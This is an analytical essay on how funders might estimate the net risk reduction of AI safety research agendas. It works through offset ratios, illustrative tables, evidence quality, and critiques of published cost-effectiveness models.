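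Before the last step, the net reduction is the sum of the gross reductions, minus the displaced risk, plus the unintended benefits. In symbols,

net reduction = Σᵢ gᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢdᵢⱼ + B,

where gᵢ is the gross reduction in risk i, dᵢⱼ is the number of points added to risk j for each point removed from risk i, and B is the total unintended benefit.

The table needs a separate row for each target because where the displaced risk goes depends on which risk is reduced. Suppose an agenda removes 1 point of takeover risk and 0.5 points of misuse risk. If each point of takeover risk removed adds 0.2 points elsewhere, and each point of misuse risk removed adds 0.6, the agenda displaces (1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5 points. Its offset ratio is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

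The examples here treat all catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who thought a takeover was twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe would count each point of misuse risk as half a point of takeover risk.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* is a useful starting point for the columns. It includes political polarisation, a false sense of security, faster AI progress and a hostile relationship with the AI systems that people try to control. The author is only about 60% confident that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far.

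### Two agendas compared

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 6%. Agenda X, a new form of feedback training, would cut that risk by a fifth. Agenda Y, a better way of testing finished models, would cut it by a tenth for the same cost. These figures and the ones in the table are invented.

| | Agenda X (points) | Agenda Y (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross reduction | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Displaced into hidden misbehaviour | 0.30 | 0.03 |
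| Displaced into misuse | 0.15 | 0 |
| Displaced through earlier deployment | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Total displaced | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| **Net reduction** | **0.45** | **0.54** |

X's gross reduction is twice Y's, but its offset ratio is 0.625 and Y's is 0.1, so Y has the larger net reduction. X would match Y's net reduction of 0.54 if its offset ratio were 0.55, because 1.2 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.54. If the funder trusts the other figures, the choice depends only on whether X's ratio is above or below 0.55.

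Unintended benefits can reverse the ranking again. If X also made refusals harder to bypass and so prevented 0.10 points of misuse, its net reduction would be 0.55 points, just ahead of Y. A funder who searched hard for X's harms but not for its benefits would pick the wrong agenda.

Earlier deployment also reduces one kind of risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power, separating the danger of each month spent at a given level of capability from the danger of each step to a higher level. Moving faster leaves less time for safety research, but it also means fewer months of exposure at each level. The 0.30 points for earlier deployment should be the net increase in risk after subtracting the reduction from shorter exposure.

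Correcting for competing risks changes little here. If all other dangers together have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent of takeover, the net reductions fall to 0.41 points for X and 0.51 for Y. With larger risks, the correction can change the break-even ratio. If takeover has a 60% chance and misuse 20%, removing a point of takeover risk lowers the total by 0.8 points, while adding a point of misuse risk raises it by only 0.4, because takeover would often have caused a catastrophe anyway. An agenda that moved risk from takeover to misuse would then break even at an offset ratio of about 2 instead of 1.

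### When to add and when to multiply

Adding up a row's entries is correct when each channel would do the same harm without the others. X's misuse entry probably meets this condition, since a criminal can benefit from a more obedient model even if it has no hidden faults.

When losses happen in sequence, the shares remaining after each one multiply, as in the formula for carbon leakage within a shared market. If rivals' responses cancel a third of a gain and the developer's own risk-taking then cancels a quarter of what is left, half the gain remains (2/3 × 3/4).

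Channels can also make each other worse. Suppose that hidden faults in a new model add 0.05 points of risk a month until researchers learn to detect them, normally six months after release, for a total of 0.30 points. If X doubles the monthly risk, it adds another 0.30. If X only brings the release forward by six months, and detection comes no sooner, the faults stay hidden for twelve months, which also adds 0.30. If X does both, the total is 0.10 × 12 = 1.20 points, a rise of 0.90 rather than the 0.60 found by estimating each channel with the other held at its old level. With misuse included, X's displaced risk when it does both would be 1.05 points, and its net reduction only 0.15.

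The opposite mistake is to count one harm under two names. For example, a false sense of security may do its damage mainly by causing earlier deployment. If a funder added another 0.30 points to X for false security, the total would again come to 1.05, but this time it would be wrong. One check is to imagine that the law fixed every release date. If that would remove both harms, they belong in one entry.

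A funder can also subtract the same displacement twice. If a study with a good comparison group measures all the fraud in a country before and after a safeguard is introduced, the result is a net reduction, because it already includes any fraud that moved to other models. Subtracting an offset from it would count that displacement again. By contrast, a laboratory test of how many requests the safeguard blocks gives only the gross reduction.

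Finally, estimates for two agendas may include the same benefit. If X removes a fifth of takeover risk and Y removes a tenth of what remains, together they reduce it from 6 points to 4.32. That is a gross reduction of 1.68 points, although the estimates for each agenda alone add up to 1.80.

### Putting a range on the ratio

A single offset ratio doesn't show how uncertain it is. A funder can instead give each channel a low, a middle and a high value. The table does this for X, with the same averages as before. Its last two columns show X's net reduction when one channel is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their averages.

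| Channel | Low | Middle | High | Net reduction if low | Net reduction if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden misbehaviour | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Misuse | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Earlier deployment | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

If the three values in each row are equally likely and the channels are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. X's offset ratio ranges from 0.17 to 1.29 and exceeds 1 in six of these, so X has a 22% chance of doing net harm. X does somewhat better than Y's 0.54 points in 15 of the 27, but Y is better on average because X does much worse if it brings deployment forward a long way. A funder who wants the lowest expected risk should choose Y.

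The table also shows which estimates to investigate. No value in the range for misuse would change the ranking, so a better estimate of it wouldn't help the funder choose. Learning the true value for hidden misbehaviour before choosing would improve the expected result by about 0.04 points, because the funder would switch to X if the value were low. Learning the true value for earlier deployment would improve it by about 0.12 points.

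Gan's model gives a similar result for a regulator who must commit to a division of computing power before knowing how safety research works. Gan tests 13 possibilities and measures regret, the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what an informed regulator could have achieved. In the main case, the worst regret is 5.90 percentage points. Knowing whether safety work also advances capability would reduce that regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. The side effect matters because it reduces the delay and lost services that safety work causes, so an informed regulator could give safety work more computing power, not because the side effect is harmful in itself. Gan still shows that a side effect can matter more to a decision than the size of the main effect.

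These calculations assume that the channels are independent, which they may not be. A company that misses hidden faults may also deploy early because its model looks safe. If X's three channels are always all high, all in the middle or all low, X's average displacement is still 0.75 points, but its chance of doing net harm rises from 22% to 33%.

A correlation between the gross reduction and the offset ratio can also change the expected net reduction. Suppose X's gross reduction is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2.0 points, and its offset ratio is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. If the two are independent, the expected net reduction is 0.45 points. If the high values always occur together, it is 0.15 points, because the offset cancels the entire reduction whenever the gross reduction is 2.0. This pattern is plausible because the techniques that work best are the most likely to persuade a company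 to deploy.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable projects, ran into this problem with its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model in 2023. The model draws each input at random from a range, independently of the others, and repeats this 150,000 times. For work on existential risk with a long future at stake, that was too few draws to produce a stable average, which switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. Rethink Priorities warns that correlations left out of the model could determine the result. For instance, if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures with the most people, the expected value of such work could be hugely negative.

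### Where the numbers can come from

The best evidence of an agenda's net effect comes from measuring it directly, with tests that aren't used in training, such as expert checks for hidden errors and comparisons with a control model. A model may still behave differently in real use, but these tests at least compare the model with and without the agenda.

Experiments with people can provide similar evidence about misuse. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models. The tasks were steps towards reconstructing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and the team removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed all three main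 tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Seventy-seven forecasters and specialists predicted the results in advance. Their median prediction for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual figure. Virologists had the highest median, at 40%, while the median among people with a record of accurate forecasting was 16%. So judgement was a poor substitute for measurement, even among people who knew the subject well.

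The trial's percentages correspond to about four successful people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The models date from mid-2025, so a funder can't use the result as the misuse entry for the much stronger models of late 2026. That would require a new trial, ideally one that compared models with and without agenda X.

The next kind of evidence is the observed behaviour of users, attackers and companies, in sources such as usage and launch records. This evidence concerns real decisions, but several things usually change at once, and the records may be poor. For example, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but Gan notes that this estimate rests on best-effort labels covering a single week. Finding out whether a safety project took resources from capability research or from other safety work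 would require much better records.

Analogies with other fields are weaker evidence because the people and incentives differ, but they can still show that a mechanism operates somewhere and when it is strong.

Argument alone is the weakest kind of evidence. It can show that a channel is possible and sometimes the direction of its effect, but rarely the size. Expert forecasts usually belong in the same category, unless the experts have relevant measurements to work from. For example, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, but nobody can observe either risk directly.

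The format of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is still useful, because the forecasters also estimated the risk under different mitigation scenarios. A funder could ask experts to estimate the risks of takeover, misuse and accidents with and without agenda X. The differences would fill in a row of the displacement table. The experts might be wrong, but they would have to consider each side effect explicitly, and later measurements could replace their estimates one at a time.

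Forecasters respond to such measurements. After Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the trial's results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together.

### Borrowing rates from crime and climate

When nobody has measured displacement for an agenda, a funder could start with a rate measured in another field. The main argument for this is that leaving displacement out of an estimate treats it as zero, and evidence from other fields suggests that zero is often too low. That evidence also suggests that displacement usually cancels only part of the gain, so anyone who assumes by default that every safety measure backfires should have to explain why AI is so different.

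The case against using estimates from other fields is that they vary too widely to be much help. Estimates for carbon run from slightly negative to 90%, and the reformulation of OxyContin may have done more harm than good. Funders could choose a carbon figure to defend an agenda they liked or a drug figure to reject one they disliked. Some of the best-known numbers, such as the 26% from crime prevention, aren't offset ratios. No field has an obvious counterpart to a training algorithm that keeps whichever errors its raters miss.

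Applying the same borrowed rate to every agenda also doesn't help a funder rank them. At an offset ratio of 0.14, the average in one review of carbon models, X's net effect would be 1.03 points and Y's 0.52, so X would still look twice as good. Displacement affects the ranking only if its rate differs between agendas, and a general average doesn't show whether it does.

It therefore makes more sense to use other fields to learn when displacement is large than to copy their rates. For each channel, the funder can check whether the conditions for large displacement hold, such as a close substitute and easy switching, and set a higher range if they do. Evidence on carbon leakage may help set the range for customers who move to a rival, and evidence on drug enforcement may help set it for determined attackers. For hidden misbehaviour, the funder is better off measuring the effect in a small model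 than using a number from either field.

### Reporting capability alongside safety

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that safety researchers routinely report both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves ordinary measures of ability, such as accuracy at recognising images or the score in a video game. They worry that a method may raise a safety score mainly by making the model more capable in general, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. Greater capability, they argue, can make AI either safer or more dangerous.

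Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice that an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this. Suppose that each extra point of accuracy usually comes with 2 extra points of detection, and that a new method adds 1 point of accuracy and 5 of detection. Only 3 of those 5 points go beyond what ordinary progress would have brought. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some real methods improve detection by more than the usual trend.

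They also advise on choosing goals. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, making its confidence match its accuracy, or making it more honest. Improving accuracy is ordinary capability research, so they recommend working on the other two. They have similar doubts about training models on users' preferences across many tasks, because users prefer cleverer models.

Hendrycks and Mazeika provide a 15-question form for assessing wider effects. One question is how the work might hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risk, and another is whether the method reduces performance so much that companies would avoid it. They fill in the form for adversarial training, which makes models resist manipulated inputs, and report that the method reduces accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive. The form deals only with existential risk, so it has no question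 about privacy, which adversarial training can weaken.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, and that the field should watch for the problem in future. They don't suggest a way to measure the effect.

A capability gain also has to be converted into added risk before it can go in the displacement table. This requires estimating how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive and how much risk that would add. If a method brought them forward by two months and each month added 0.05 points, the entry would be 0.10. There is no reliable figure for either estimate. The measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for are still among the easiest parts of the calculation to improve, because they take few resources and come from direct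 tests.

### Published cost-effectiveness models

Few people have published estimates of what AI safety work achieves for its cost. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) complain that such estimates are rare even among donors who insist on them elsewhere. A participant in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a discussion named after a charity evaluator, suggests that this is partly because criticising colleagues in a small, close field is socially difficult and large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses.

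Existing models either leave out harm or treat it as a single probability that a project backfires. Multiplying that probability by the size of the harm relative to the benefit, then dividing by the probability of a benefit, gives an average offset ratio.

| Model | Treatment of harm | Implied offset ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hazem's career calculator | None | 0 |
| Hazem's suggested amendment | 10% chance of harm, as large as the benefit would have been | 0.11 |
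| Rethink Priorities' default for a large AI project | If there is any effect, 30% chance of harm, 30% as large as the benefit | 0.13 |
| Rethink Priorities' twelve scenarios | If there is any effect, 10% or 45% chance of harm, between 10% and 100% as large | 0.01 to 0.82 |

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates that one new researcher does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to effective global health charities. The calculation assumes that each doubling of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5%, a figure that isn't based on measurements. Michael Dickens commented that the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. Hazem hadn't considered this and suggested the amendment in the table. Dickens thought adjusting the inputs mattered less than having a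 theory of how past safety work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it.

Rethink Priorities' defaults come from a discussion in *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, which argues that people who judge agendas by scale, neglectedness and solvability should also consider how sure they are that the effect is good. The twelve scenarios come from Laura Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities. In those with a 45% chance of harm, even a slight aversion to making things worse turned a worthwhile project into one that a funder should reject. Agenda X, which has a 22% chance of doing net harm, might also lose its appeal for a cautious funder.

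Duffy acknowledges that the report covers only first-order effects and assumes that every project is beneficial on average. The report therefore rules out offset ratios above 1, which are the ones Dai and Trammell warn about. A single probability of backfiring also leaves out what would go wrong, so a funder can't check it against evidence or use it to explain why one agenda should displace more risk than another.

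The omission also affects estimates of how much society should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing. The answer depends on how effective the spending is. If the average offset ratio were 0.5, an estimate of effectiveness based on gross risk reductions would be twice the net figure.

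### Are invented numbers worse than none?

Someone might object that this method makes guesswork look scientific. Displacement is hard to observe, so most entries in the table will come from argument, and an opponent could discredit an agenda by inventing a large enough offset. Rethink Priorities says of its own model that replacing ignorance with a somewhat arbitrary range can create false confidence.

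Hazem's calculator, for example, attributed its default 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group. A member later pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the lower number came from. Readers would have had more reason to doubt the figure if Hazem had labelled it a guess.

Leaving displacement out of an estimate means guessing that the offset ratio is zero for every agenda, which is probably wrong for some of them. It also favours the agendas with the most side effects.

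The funder doesn't have to settle on a single ratio, either. To choose between X and Y, the funder can compare the likely range of X's ratio with the break-even ratio of 0.55, which follows from the gross reductions and Y's small offset. If the evidence suggests a range of 0.1 to 0.3, X is the better choice, and a more exact figure would make no difference. If the range is 0.2 to 1.3, the ranking by gross reduction can't be trusted. In a case where the break-even ratio is 0.95 and the only evidence of displacement is a plausible story, the funder has little reason to abandon the agenda.

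An invented input may also turn out not to affect the conclusion. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, which many people would reject. But lowering it to 25% doesn't change the answer to one of Gan's main questions, whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Changing the assumption about how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers can reverse that answer. Without invented numbers, Gan wouldn't have found out which of the two assumptions deserved attention.

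The objection is right about how to present the results. A net reduction of 0.45 points looks like a measurement when quoted without the table. Each entry should include its range and the kind of evidence for it, so readers can see whether a number comes from an experiment or a hunch.

The funder also has to examine competing agendas equally closely. If critics have suggested ten ways X could backfire and nobody has looked for any in Y, X's offset ratio will be higher for that reason alone. Filling in the same columns for both agendas reduces this bias if the funder marks unexamined entries as unknown and gives them a range instead of leaving them at zero.
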